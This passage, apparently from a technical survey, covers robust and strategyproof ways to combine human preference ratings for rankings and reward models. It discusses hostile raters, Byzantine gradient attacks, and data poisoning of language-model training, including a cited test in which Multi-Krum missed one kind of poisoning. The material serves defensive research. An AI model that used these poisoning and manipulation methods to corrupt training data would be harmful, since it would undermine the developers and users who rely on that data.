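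The limit of L = 0.1 applies to the last step, where Solidago combines users' scores with a regularized quantile. It restricts a user's direct effect on a video, but not their total effect through scales, spread and zero point. In Hoang and colleagues' simulations of resistance to hostile users, the scaling step had a limit of 1, ten times higher. They state that they have no end-to-end security guarantee, and proving one may be difficult. If a calibration rater leaves, the next most active user replaces them. Allouah and colleagues warned about this kind of change in the reference group.

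### The deployment and the simulated trade-off

In September 2024, Hoang and colleagues reported that more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. That is about 19 comparisons per user. Each comparison involves two videos, so the average video appeared in about 11 comparisons, often including several from the same person. In the public part of the data, only 484 videos had at least 100 comparisons from at least ten contributors. Almost every video therefore has far less participation than Mehestan's theorem requires, and its score depends heavily on how many people have rated it.

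The deployment shows that the method can run at this scale, although an update took 40 minutes, so users could not immediately see the effect of a comparison. The deployment is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since nobody knows the videos' true scores. Several active users welcomed the new algorithm, but Hoang and colleagues did not survey users systematically.

The accuracy tests used artificial data. The simulations with 30 users tested four limits on each user's influence in the last step (0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3), with shares of honest users from 1% to 100%. The honest users shared a broad preference but differed individually. Low limits held up better against hostile users, while high limits were more accurate when most users were honest. However, these simulations used a median in the last step, and Tournesol uses a 20% quantile.

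In a second set of simulations, with 100 items, users tended to compare videos they already liked, as they do on Tournesol. Hoang and colleagues varied the limit in the scaling step from 1 to 100. The bias reduced accuracy most at low limits, where the software barely rescaled anyone. The first simulations, which had no such bias, used a limit of 1. A setting that looks safe and accurate when people judge videos at random may therefore be much less accurate when they choose what to judge. Other settings can be tested on synthetic data by installing the software as a Python package, Tournesol's *Algorithms for Secure Algorithmic Governance*.

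Hoang and colleagues mention training language models on Tournesol's scores only as a future possibility. Doing so would require inferring from a user's comparisons how that user would score videos they haven't compared, which the researchers have so far avoided for security reasons. A reward model has to make such inferences because a chatbot constantly produces responses that nobody has rated.

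## Byzantine-resilient ranking and training

The word "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where engineers design networks to keep working even if some machines behave arbitrarily. A bad machine may only have stalled, but the engineers plan for it to send whatever does the most harm. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, applied this to training spread over many computers, assuming that the bad computers know the algorithm and everything the good ones send, and can work together. *ProDiGy* (2025) still uses these assumptions, with fewer than half of the participants bad.

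*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) applies the model to raters. A single adversary controls F of the K raters and can make them report anything. It knows the algorithm, the true scores, the list of pairs and the honest raters' answers. The developer doesn't know which raters the adversary controls. The other K − F raters are honest and all choose according to the same Bradley–Terry model and scores.

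A Byzantine-resilient method is designed to recover the scores that the honest raters share, whereas a cap limits every rater, honest or not. The method may give one rater no influence and another a lot. Its guarantee fails once half of the raters are bad, while the regularized median's limit holds even if every rater is hostile. But a Byzantine-resilient method can guarantee that the error shrinks towards zero as the data grow, whatever the bad raters do.

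### Rank Centrality

Datar and colleagues start from a method that *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) introduced for turning comparisons into scores. The method uses a walker who moves at random from item to item. An item's opponents are the items that raters have compared it with, and d is the largest number of opponents that any item has. At each step, the walker at item i picks opponent j with probability 1/d, then moves there with a probability equal to the share of comparisons between i and j that j won. Otherwise the walker stays at i. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. Beating a strong item raises the score more than beating a weak one, because the walker is at the strong item more often.

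In the example where A won 60 comparisons and B won 40, the walker goes from B to A with probability 0.6 and from A to B with probability 0.4, so it spends 60% of the time at A. The ratio of the two scores is 1.5, and its logarithm is 0.41, the same gap as in the Bradley–Terry fit. With honest raters, n items and k comparisons per pair, the relative error shrinks roughly as √(log n/(kd)). In simulations, Negahban and colleagues found the method as accurate as maximum likelihood.

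Bad raters cause an error that more data can't remove. Suppose honest raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, which makes A's true score three times B's. If 20% of all raters always choose B, A wins 0.8 × 75% = 60% of the comparisons and its estimated score is 1.5 times B's, no matter how many people take part. If a third of raters always choose B, the two items tie.

Datar and colleagues prove that this happens with many items too. If a fixed share of raters always choose the weaker item, the relative error stays above a constant for some true scores. A rule that gave every item the same score would also have a constant error.

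### Looking for raters who deviate jointly

It is impossible to tell from one answer whether a rater is bad, because honest raters sometimes prefer the weaker item. Byzantine Spectral Ranking therefore looks at many answers from the same person. For each item i, it works as follows:

1. Pick k raters at random and ask each of them to compare i with all of its opponents.
2. Split the opponents into two groups. For each rater, count the answers that fit the pattern "i beats everything in the first group and loses to everything in the second".
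3. Flag the raters whose count is far from the median count.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every possible split.
5. If any split has more flagged raters than chance would explain, discard those raters' answers about i.

Rank Centrality then computes the scores from the remaining answers.

The method needs all the splits because a bad rater's total can look normal. Suppose i has 100 opponents, all exactly as good as i. An honest rater will prefer i about 50 times, give or take 5. A bad rater who always prefers i to 50 of them and never to the other 50 also has a total of 50. But when the method splits the opponents into those two groups, all 100 of the bad rater's answers fit the pattern of favoring i against the first group and not the second, compared with about 50 of an honest rater's.

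The median count is a good reference point as long as most raters are honest. The method removes raters only when too many stand out, so it keeps most honest raters and leaves in bad ones who barely affect the scores.

If F is at most (1 − ε)K/2 and k is at least 18d/ε², Datar and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

relative error ≤ 480 · b^(5/2) · max(d/k, √(log k/d′)),

where d′ is the smallest number of opponents any item has and b is the ratio of the highest true score to the lowest. The second term reflects how much the bad raters can get away with. Honest counts vary by chance, so the method has to tolerate deviations of about √(d log k) answers out of d. Bad raters can deviate by that much without consequences, and adding more raters doesn't stop them. Only more comparisons per rater would.

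These requirements are far beyond any real preference dataset. If 40% of raters are bad, ε is 0.2, and an item with 100 opponents needs 45,000 raters who each compare it with all 100. Even if all items are equally good, the bound falls below 100% only when each item has millions of opponents. The theorem shows that resilience is possible in principle, but gives little idea of how accurate the method would be on real data.

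### The faster version and its tests

The number of splits doubles with each extra opponent. If each item has only about log n opponents, the running time is still polynomial in n, but it grows at least as fast as n^(5C² + 1), where C sets how many opponents each item has. For C = 1, this is n⁶.

The faster version divides an item's opponents into buckets of about log₂ n opponents each and tests each bucket separately, which cuts the running time to about n², where n is the number of items. With 200 items and 105 opponents each, it checks about 2,700 splits per item instead of 2¹⁰⁵. But the main term in its error bound is √(log log n/log n), which falls by only about a fifth when the number of items grows from 200 to a million.

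Datar and colleagues tested the faster version on 200 artificial items with 100 raters per pair. By their calculation, the thresholds from the proof would never flag anyone with fewer than about 10²¹ items, so they used looser ones. The bad raters followed one of four strategies, such as always choosing the weaker item or voting according to a fixed random order. When 30% of raters chose the weaker item, Rank Centrality's ranking was essentially random. The fixed order hurt the faster version most, but even then its error was only about half of Rank Centrality's. The faster version's error gradually fell with more items and more raters per pair, while Rank Centrality's stayed the same.

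They also used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. The original version had a lower error than Rank Centrality for most strategies and shares of bad raters, even though the "true" scores came from running Rank Centrality on the clean data. But in both tests the bad raters used simple strategies that weren't adapted to the method, so the results don't show how it would do against the adversary in the theorem. Datar and colleagues also note that few real datasets identify the raters or have one person compare the same item with many others. Preference datasets for chatbots usually lack both features.

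A gentler alternative is to estimate how reliable each rater is. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, give each rater u an accuracy γ, and in the Bradley–Terry case u prefers A to B with probability σ(γ · (r(A) − r(B))). If a rater always votes in reverse, γ becomes negative and their answers become useful evidence. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a small test of a similar idea, in which one rater answered "A" on every item. The model learned this habit, and the average uncertainty about the items barely changed. But a constant "A" is about the easiest bad behaviour to recognise, and neither approach has a guarantee against raters who behave arbitrarily.

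Other researchers instead limit what the adversary can do. *CURATRON* (2024) models corruption in preference data for language models as affecting a limited share of the pairs of items. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (2026) considers an adversary who influences which pairs the raters compare. Extra comparisons can make random-walk methods less accurate, which matters wherever raters choose what to judge.

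### Why no method works once half of the raters are bad

Suppose half of the raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, and the other half prefer B to A 75% of the time. Perhaps the first half are honest and A is better, or the second half are honest and B is better. The data look the same either way, so any algorithm produces each possible result with the same probability in both cases.

No algorithm can get close to the truth more than half of the time in both cases. If one did, the two probabilities would add up to more than 1, so some result would have to be close to the truth in both cases. That is impossible, because A's score is three times B's in one case and a third of it in the other. If more than half of the raters are bad, the extra ones can vote honestly, and the same argument applies.

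Datar and colleagues prove this for any number of items, however much data or computing power the developer has. The bad raters only have to vote like honest people with different tastes.

### Krum, medians and trimmed means for gradients

Researchers apply Byzantine resilience to a neural reward model's training steps because the model has no short list of scores to test. At each step, the server sends the current parameters to each rater (or "client"), who sends back a gradient computed from their own comparisons. The server then combines the gradients into one update.

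Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single bad client can control any weighted average. Suppose four honest raters send the gradients (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 1), which average (3, 3). A fifth rater can change the average to (−3, −3) by sending (−27, −27).

It might seem safe to pick the gradient that is closest to all the others, as measured by the sum of squared distances. But two bad raters can defeat this rule: one sends something so extreme that the average moves far away, and the other sends that average, which then has the smallest sum. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, avoids the problem by ignoring distant gradients. With n raters, of whom at most f are bad:

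1. For each gradient, find the n − f − 2 others closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to them. This is the gradient's score.
3. Use the gradient with the lowest score as the update.

In the example, n = 5 and f = 1, so each score covers the two nearest gradients. The honest gradients score 22, 10, 22 and 34, and the bad one scores 3,427. Krum chooses (2, 4).

Multi-Krum averages the m gradients with the lowest scores instead of using only one. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean take the median or trimmed mean of each parameter separately. The table also includes a bad rater who sends (1, 1), which does not stand out.

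| Rule (honest average: 3, 3) | Bad rater sends (−27, −27) | Bad rater sends (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−3, −3) | (2.6, 2.6) |
| Krum | (2, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | (3, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | (2.3, 2.3) | (2.3, 2.3) |

All four robust rules stop the crude attack. Against the subtle attack, the plain mean comes closest to the honest average, and Multi-Krum drops the honest rater who sent (5, 1) but keeps the bad one. Krum also gives one rater complete control over each step, which is nearly the opposite of capping each rater's influence.

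Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires more than 2f + 2 raters, where f is the number of bad ones. It also assumes that the honest gradients are independent draws from a single distribution and lie close to the true gradient. With 100 raters and 10 bad ones, the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient must be less than about 5% of the true gradient's length. Suppose all comparisons are of one pair, honest raters choose the better response 75% of the time, and the fit is just starting. Each rater would then need about 1,300 comparisons for every gradient they send. Krum may work with fewer, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. Krum also computes the distance between every pair of gradients, over all the parameters, at each step. For 1,000 raters, that is about 500,000 distances per step.

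Practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves that a slightly adapted version is resilient if fewer than half of the clients are bad. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) derive bounds that can be used to compare Multi-Krum with Krum. They measure a rule by its worst squared distance from the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest gradients. Lower is better, and no rule can get below f/(n − 2f) when f of n raters are bad. With 100 raters and 10 bad ones, that minimum is 0.125. Multi-Krum with m = 90 is between 0.5 and 2.6, and Krum is between 1.2 and 6.6. Because the measure is relative to the variance, the same value allows a larger error when honest raters disagree more.

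### From bad gradients to bad labels

Defenses against arbitrary gradients can be useful even in ordinary RLHF, where raters submit labels and the developer computes the gradients, because under certain conditions false data can have nearly the same effect as false gradients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove this in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* for a setting where each user has a personal model and a penalty ties it to a shared one. If a user can steer the shared model to a target by sending false gradients that converge, they can also bring it arbitrarily close to that target by submitting only false data.

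Their proof first finds a personal model that would produce, without any manipulation, the gradient the attack converges to. The attacking user then labels data as if that model were their real opinion, and with enough labels the system learns it. This works only if the losses are convex and any user who supplies enough data ends up with the personal model their data describe. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that logistic regression meets both conditions if the data are varied enough. A Bradley–Terry fit with a linear reward is a logistic regression on feature differences, so the result should cover it. For deep networks, the theory essentially applies only when all layers except the last are fixed.

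The equivalence also means that known limits on Byzantine learning, including the one-half limit, apply to false labels. With F bad users out of N, no algorithm can guarantee an error below F/(N − F) times the largest difference between two honest users' preferred models. This bound is 11% of the largest difference with 10 bad users in 100, and 43% with 30. More data doesn't lower this bound. Datar and colleagues could guarantee an error that approaches zero only because they assumed that all honest raters share the same scores.

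Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested a simple defence on images of handwritten digits. One hostile user tried to make the shared model mislabel every digit, against ten honest users with 6,000 images each. The attack succeeded when the training penalty used the squared distance between personal and shared models, but failed when it used the plain distance. The plain distance limits how strongly each user can pull on the shared model, as the geometric median does, and in this test that limit was enough to stop the attack.

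Sparse data weaken all of these rules. In a recommender system, only the people who have used an item send gradients for it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, calculate that 97% of items in data from the Steam games platform have fewer than 200 interactions. If 5% of clients were malicious, up to 197 of them could send gradients for the same item. They could outnumber the honest clients on most items and control the median there. In a neural reward model, every rater's gradient covers all the parameters, but only a few raters may have judged responses on a rare topic.

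### Preference training on raters' own devices

In federated learning, people's data stay on their own devices, which send only model updates to a server, so raters do send something like gradients. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for federated RLHF. In its basic method, FedBis, each client trains a model to choose the better of two responses, and the server averages these models. FedBiscuit groups clients with similar preferences, trains one model per group and picks the better response by the models' majority vote. Both methods improved the responses of Gemma and LLaMA. The grouping is meant to handle honest disagreement and make the reward harder for the language model to exploit, but it isn't a defence against malicious clients.

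Most later work is also about disagreement. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that when equally large groups of clients held opposing preferences, an averaged reward model did no better than random guessing until clients adapted it to their own data. An even split, which defeats any Byzantine-resilient method, therefore also makes a shared reward useless when every client is honest. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) finds that FedBiscuit and a federated version of DPO often make a model more harmless but less helpful.

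Groups can also send rewards instead of gradients. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways of combining these rewards, from taking the lowest value reported by any group to taking the highest, and *APPA* (2026) adapts the combination during training. Both are designed for fairness between groups, but taking the minimum lets one group lower the reward of any response by reporting a low value.

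Evidence on malicious clients is scarce. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested Multi-Krum on a 7-billion-parameter language model with two malicious clients out of ten, and found that Multi-Krum caught ordinary poisoning but missed another kind. The test used instruction tuning, not a reward model. In *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) rate work on Byzantine robustness for preference training as "early". They point out that Krum and the coordinate-wise median assume honest clients have similar gradients, which is false when their preferences differ. Their own experiment used a model with about 16 million parameters, 120 preference pairs and five clients, all honest.

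As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a test of Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean on a large reward model with malicious raters, or to have tried Byzantine Spectral Ranking on chatbot preferences. Jiang and colleagues propose a benchmark in which, for example, 10% of clients are malicious and researchers measure how well the resulting model serves the honest ones.

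## Median rules for raters who misreport on purpose

A cap limits how far a rater can move the result, but it doesn't stop a rater from gaining by lying. Suppose 100 raters score an answer from 0 to 10 and the developer takes the mean. No rater can move the mean by more than 0.1. But if the mean is 6, a rater who thinks it should be 5 can still bring it closer to 5 by reporting 0. If many raters do this, the developer can learn little from the scores about what raters really think.

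A strategyproof rule removes that incentive, because no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. But such a rule doesn't necessarily limit anyone's influence. If the developer always adopts one particular rater's opinion, that rater has no reason to lie, and neither do the others, since their reports have no effect.

### Why the median removes the gain from lying

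In the simplest case, raters choose a single number, such as how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Taking the median of their reports gives them no reason to misreport if their preferences are single-peaked, as defined in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011). A rater's preferences are single-peaked if the rater has one favourite value, the peak, and prefers closer values to farther ones on each side of it. The rater may rank values on opposite sides of the peak in any way.

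Suppose three raters want 3, 4 and 8. The mean of their honest reports is 5, but the rater who wants 4 can bring it down to 4 by reporting 1. If the developer takes the median instead, honest reports give 4. The rater who wants 3 can't lower it, because any report up to 4 leaves it at 4 and any higher report raises it. Likewise, the rater who wants 8 can only leave it at 4 or lower it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that the same argument works for any odd number of raters, because a lie either leaves the median where it is or moves it further from the value the liar wants.

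With an even number of raters, the usual convention of taking the midpoint of the two middle values restores the incentive to misreport. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two raters who want 0 and 1. If both report honestly, the midpoint is 0.5, but the first rater can get 0 by reporting −1. Always taking the lower middle value removes this incentive, as does adding one fixed vote.

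In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified all the strategyproof rules for n raters with single-peaked preferences that treat raters alike and never choose a value when everyone would prefer another. Each rule takes the median of the n reported peaks and n − 1 fixed values, often called phantom voters. If the developer drops the last requirement, the number of phantoms rises to n + 1.

The developer can choose where to put the phantoms. Suppose seven of ten raters want 0 and three want 10. The ordinary median is 0. With phantoms at each whole number from 1 to 9, the median of all 19 values is 3, which is also the mean of the ten reports. Spreading the phantoms evenly gives a strategyproof approximation to the mean, and here it also prevents any one rater from moving the result by more than 1 by changing their report.

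The regularized median is also a phantom rule. For n raters, it equals the median of their scores and n + 1 phantoms at −nL, −(n − 2)L and so on up to nL. For the scores 1, 2, 2 and 3 with L = 0.1, the phantoms are −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the median of all nine values is 0.4, as before. The regularized median is therefore strategyproof for raters who want an item's score as close as possible to their own.

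Other rules that cap each rater's influence can still reward exaggeration. The robustified mean equals the ordinary mean once enough people have rated an item, so a rater can shift the result by exaggerating mildly. In the version of the regularized median that allows for uncertain scores, a rater has little influence when the result is close to their own score, and can gain more by exaggerating.

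| Rule for one score | Limit on one rater's influence | Can a rater gain by lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no limits on scores | None | Yes |
| Mean of n scores from 0 to 10 | 10/n | Yes |
| Robustified mean | L | Yes |
| Median (odd number of raters) | None | No |
| Regularized median | L | No |
| One fixed rater decides | None | No |

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses an older test that makes the difference between a median and a cap clearer. A rule is strategyproof exactly when each rater in effect chooses from a menu of results that depends only on the others' reports, and an honest report gets the rater their favourite result on that menu. If two of three raters report 3 and 8, the third rater's menu under the median is every value from 3 to 8. A cap limits how far apart the results on the menu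 can be.

### When raters care about what the system does

A rater may care only about which answer the trained system gives, not the exact score each answer gets. The median score is then no longer strategyproof. Suppose two raters score answer A at 0.4 and 0.8, and both score answer B at 0.5. A third rater honestly scores A at 0.45 and B at 0.4. The medians are 0.45 for A and 0.5 for B, so the system learns to give B. If the third rater reports 0.8 for A instead, A's median rises to 0.8 and the system gives A, which this rater prefers.

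Kleine Buening and colleagues define strategyproofness in terms of the final policy. A method is ε-strategyproof if a rater who lies can raise the policy's average reward, under that rater's true reward function, by at most ε. It is strategyproof if ε = 0.

The paper's simplest example has two raters and two options. Each option has two features, and each rater's reward is a weighted sum of them. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature, with true weights (1, 0), and rater 2 only about the second, with weights (0, 1). The developer has enough data to learn the reported weights exactly and picks the option with the highest total reward.

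| Option | Features | Rater 1's true reward | Rater 2's true reward | True total | Total if rater 1 reports (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If both raters report honestly, the developer picks a. But rater 1 can cancel out rater 2's support for a by pretending to dislike the second feature. The developer then picks b, rater 1 gains 1/4, rater 2 loses 1/2, and the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

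Limiting the size of the weights doesn't prevent this. If the developer scales any weight vector longer than 1 down to length 1, rater 1's false report becomes about (0.71, −0.71). Option b's reported total is then 0.53, still higher than a's 0.5.

A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. If rater 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2), option a gives both raters 1/2 and option b gives rater 2 only 3/8, so the method picks a. If rater 1 falsely reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth 0 to rater 1, and the method picks b.

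The damage in these examples is small, but the proof that one strategic rater can ruin a policy uses the same trick on a feature that nobody cares about. In a simplified version, ten of eleven raters put a weight of 0.1 on the first feature, and the eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second. Option A has features (0.99, 0, 0) and option B has (0, 0.01, 1). Summed over all raters, A is worth 0.99 and B is worth 0.01, all of it to the eleventh rater. If that rater instead reports a weight of 1 on the third feature alone, B appears to be worth 1 and wins, so the rater gains 0.01 and the other ten lose the entire 0.99 they would have had from A.

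If each rater's weights were capped at a length of 0.1, the false report would add only 0.1 to B. So a cap can prevent the most destructive lies even when raters still have a reason to tell smaller ones.

### Why strategyproofness can cost so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total reward, no matter how much data it has.

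The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings when voters may rank the options in any order. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three options can win, then one voter is a dictator, meaning that voter's favourite always wins.

To apply the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into a reward-learning problem. Each candidate becomes an action with its own feature. A rater's favourite action is worth 1, their second choice almost 1, and everything else almost 0. A strategyproof learning method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so the method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two actions.

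A method that obeys one rater can choose a poor action. Suppose it obeys the first of ten raters, who ranks A first and B second, while the other nine rank B first and A last. The method picks A, whose total value to the raters is about 1, although B's is almost 10. A method that only chooses between two fixed actions can also do badly, because all the raters may consider both nearly worthless.

Randomness doesn't remove the limit. Allan Gibbard showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance can only be a random mix of rules where one rater decides and rules that choose between two fixed options. If each of the ten raters has a different favourite that is almost worthless to the others, and all ten share a second choice, then drawing a rater at random and following that rater's choice gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost 10.

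These are worst cases, and even a dictator may choose well when raters largely agree. The theorem also assumes that raters might hold any ranking, so it doesn't rule out the median for single-peaked preferences. A developer who wants strategyproofness with smaller losses must therefore make assumptions about what raters can want or what the system can do.

### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues make such an assumption in their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is here an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to one rater's labels. The method assumes that every rater's reward is linear in d known features. The k raters each label n comparisons that the developer has chosen. The method then works as follows:

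1. Fit a list of d weights to each rater's labels separately.
2. Around each fit, draw a confidence set, which contains all the weights that the rater's labels don't rule out.
3. Pick one list of weights from each rater's set and take the median of each weight separately. Do this for every possible combination of picks, and collect the results in a median set.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any weights in the median set.
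5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Steps 4 and 5 are the pessimistic part. They favour policies that would still do well if the fits were somewhat wrong.

Kleine Buening and colleagues make a crucial assumption about the average amount of each feature in a policy's outputs. They assume that the achievable combinations of these averages form a hyperrectangle, a box in d dimensions, so the developer can set each average anywhere between its minimum and maximum without affecting the others. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative weight.

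Only the sign of each median weight matters, so the raters in effect take a separate majority vote on whether to have more or less of each of the d features. Suppose there are three raters and two features, detail and humour, which can each range from −1 to 1.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on humour |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Rater 2 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Rater 3 | −3 | 0.4 |
| Median | 0.1 | −0.2 |
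| Sum | −2 | −0.3 |

Using the median weights produces a system with as much detail and as little humour as possible. Rater 3, who hates detail, could report a weight of −300 instead of −3 without changing the result. Reporting a positive weight would only strengthen the majority for detail.

The example with answers A and B doesn't satisfy the assumption. A system that gives A more often has to give B less often, so a rater can make A more likely by exaggerating its score. Features of a chatbot's answers are often linked in a similar way. For example, more detailed answers tend to be longer.

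### What the guarantees are worth

If the developer knew every rater's weights as reported, the method would be exactly strategyproof. With weights estimated from labels, a rater's gain from lying is, with high probability, at most about

constant × κ × √(d/n),

leaving out a logarithmic term. The more labels each rater gives, the less there is to gain, and four times as many labels halve the bound. The factor κ is larger when the rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the system could adopt. It covers all possible policies, and not just the best one, because a lie could lead to any of them. Raters can't change κ by lying, since the developer chooses the comparisons.

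The remaining incentive to exaggerate comes from noise. Suppose the options differ in one feature, and a rater who slightly prefers more of it honestly chooses the option with more of it 55% of the time. After 25 labels, there is about a 31% chance that most of them point the wrong way and the fitted weight has the wrong sign. The rater can avoid this by always choosing the option with more of the feature. After 400 honest labels, the chance falls to about 2%, so the rater has much less reason to exaggerate.

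Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the welfare loss, which is how far the policy's average reward across raters falls short of the best possible. If raters are honest, or follow any strategy that is always at least as good for them as the alternatives, the loss is of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The term √(d/k) is the loss from using a median when the goal is the average, and it falls as the number of raters, k, grows. The term k√(d/n) comes from errors in the fitted weights. It falls as the number of labels per rater, n, grows, but rises with the number of raters because errors in all k fits can affect the median.

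With d = 10 features and k = 100 raters, √(d/k) is 0.32. Bringing k√(d/n) down to 0.1 would take ten million labels from each rater. Four times as many raters would halve √(d/k), but each would need to give sixteen times as many labels to keep k√(d/n) from growing. These figures leave out constants, one of which is about 22 if scores can reach 3 and about 150 if they can reach 5. The factor k may be partly an artifact of the proof, since it remains in the bound even when all raters have identical preferences.

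A more serious problem with the √(d/k) bound is that its proof assumes the median of many raters' weights approaches their average. This is true if opinions spread symmetrically around the average, but not in general. Suppose the population is split equally among people like raters 1, 2 and 3 in the table. However many of them the developer recruits, the median weight on detail stays at 0.1 while the average is −0.67. The method will keep choosing maximum detail, at a loss of 1.33 per rater compared with the best policy. This happens because the median ignores how strongly raters hold their preferences, which is also why exaggeration is useless. The bound therefore needs the further assumption that the median and the average agree, or at least have the same sign.

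These results are all theoretical and cover rewards that are linear in fixed features. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave other reward functions to future work. A reward model in which every layer is trained has no equivalent list of weights whose medians a developer could take.

### Coordinate-wise and geometric medians

Pessimistic Median of MLEs uses a coordinate-wise median. The geometric median seems a natural alternative, since it is robust to a minority of bad raters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues studied how much one rater can gain by misreporting when the geometric median is used. They assume that each rater wants to minimize the straight-line distance between the result and their own target point.

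With three raters, the geometric median is the point where they pull equally hard in directions 120° apart. Suppose rater 1 wants (0, 0), rater 2 wants a point extremely far to the right, and rater 3 wants (−0.5, −2.6). If all three are honest, the result is about (0.5, −0.87), which is 2.0 from rater 3's target. If rater 3 instead reports (0.5, −2.6), the result moves to about (1, −1.73), which is only 1.73 from that target. The lie moves the result 0.5 farther from rater 3's target horizontally but about 0.87 closer vertically. In this kind of example, an honest report leaves the result up to about 1.15 times as far from the rater's target as the best lie would.

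The gain can be much larger. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed factor limits it for every set of raters. The worst cases arise when the other raters disagree almost entirely along one line. A rater then gains by reporting a point closer to that line than their real target. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarised, which increases the incentive to misreport. The result could ignore every other dimension.

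For a large number of raters whose reports come from a fixed, smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, there is a limit on the gain. It depends on how steeply the raters' average distance from a point rises as the point moves away from the geometric median. Let Λ be the ratio between the curvature in the steepest direction and in the flattest. Honesty then leaves the result at most about

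(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ)

times as far from the target as the best lie would. If Λ = 1, there is nothing to gain. The factor is 1.25 for Λ = 4 and about 5 for Λ = 100. In a simulation with 500,000 points in two dimensions and strategic voters with 1% of the voting power, the possible gain likewise grew as the points became more stretched out in one direction.

Stretching or squeezing the space before taking the geometric median can reduce raters' incentive to misreport. But the right amount depends on how much raters care about each dimension and how polarised they are on it, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to compute that amount.

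The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof in this setting because each coordinate is a separate single-peaked choice. In the example with three raters, it gives (0, 0), which is 2.6 away from rater 3's target, but rater 3 can't improve on that by lying. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, Kim and Roush showed in 1984 that in two dimensions, the only strategyproof rules that treat all voters alike and change continuously with their reports are coordinate-wise medians, possibly with phantoms.

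The coordinate-wise median can produce a result that nobody would choose. Suppose three raters divide a budget among three purposes, and each wants to spend all of it on a different one. Their reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which spends nothing, while the geometric median gives each purpose a third. All three raters would prefer the equal split, and could get it under the coordinate-wise median by agreeing to report it. A strategyproof rule, under which no rater can gain by lying alone, may therefore still let raters gain by lying together.

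### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues found strategyproof methods that don't require the achievable outcomes to form a box. They too assume linear rewards, but they take each rater's reported weights as given and don't model how a developer estimates them. The deployed system faces many queries, each a choice between two answers, and a rater's weights imply a vote on each query.

The developer then needs a rule that turns the votes on a query into a probability of giving each answer. More votes for an answer must never make it less likely, and a unanimous vote must decide the query. Majority voting meets these conditions. So does random dictatorship, which draws one rater at random for each query and gives the answer that rater prefers. Raters can have different probabilities of being drawn, as long as those probabilities don't depend on what the raters report.

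To prove that honesty is best, let f be the probability of choosing the first answer minus that of choosing the second, and let g be the first answer's reward to a given rater minus the second's. Compared with choosing by coin flip, the rater gains ½·f·g on that query, and the total gain is the average over all queries. A vote for the first answer can only raise f, which helps the rater if g is positive and hurts if g is negative. An honest vote is therefore best on every query, and honest weights produce honest votes on all of them.

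Only the direction of a rater's preference on each query counts. In the example with options a and b, rater 1 votes for b whether the report is (1, 0) or (1, −1), so the lie doesn't change the vote. Random dictatorship that gives each rater an equal chance picks each option half the time, for an average total of 0.875, compared with 1 for a.

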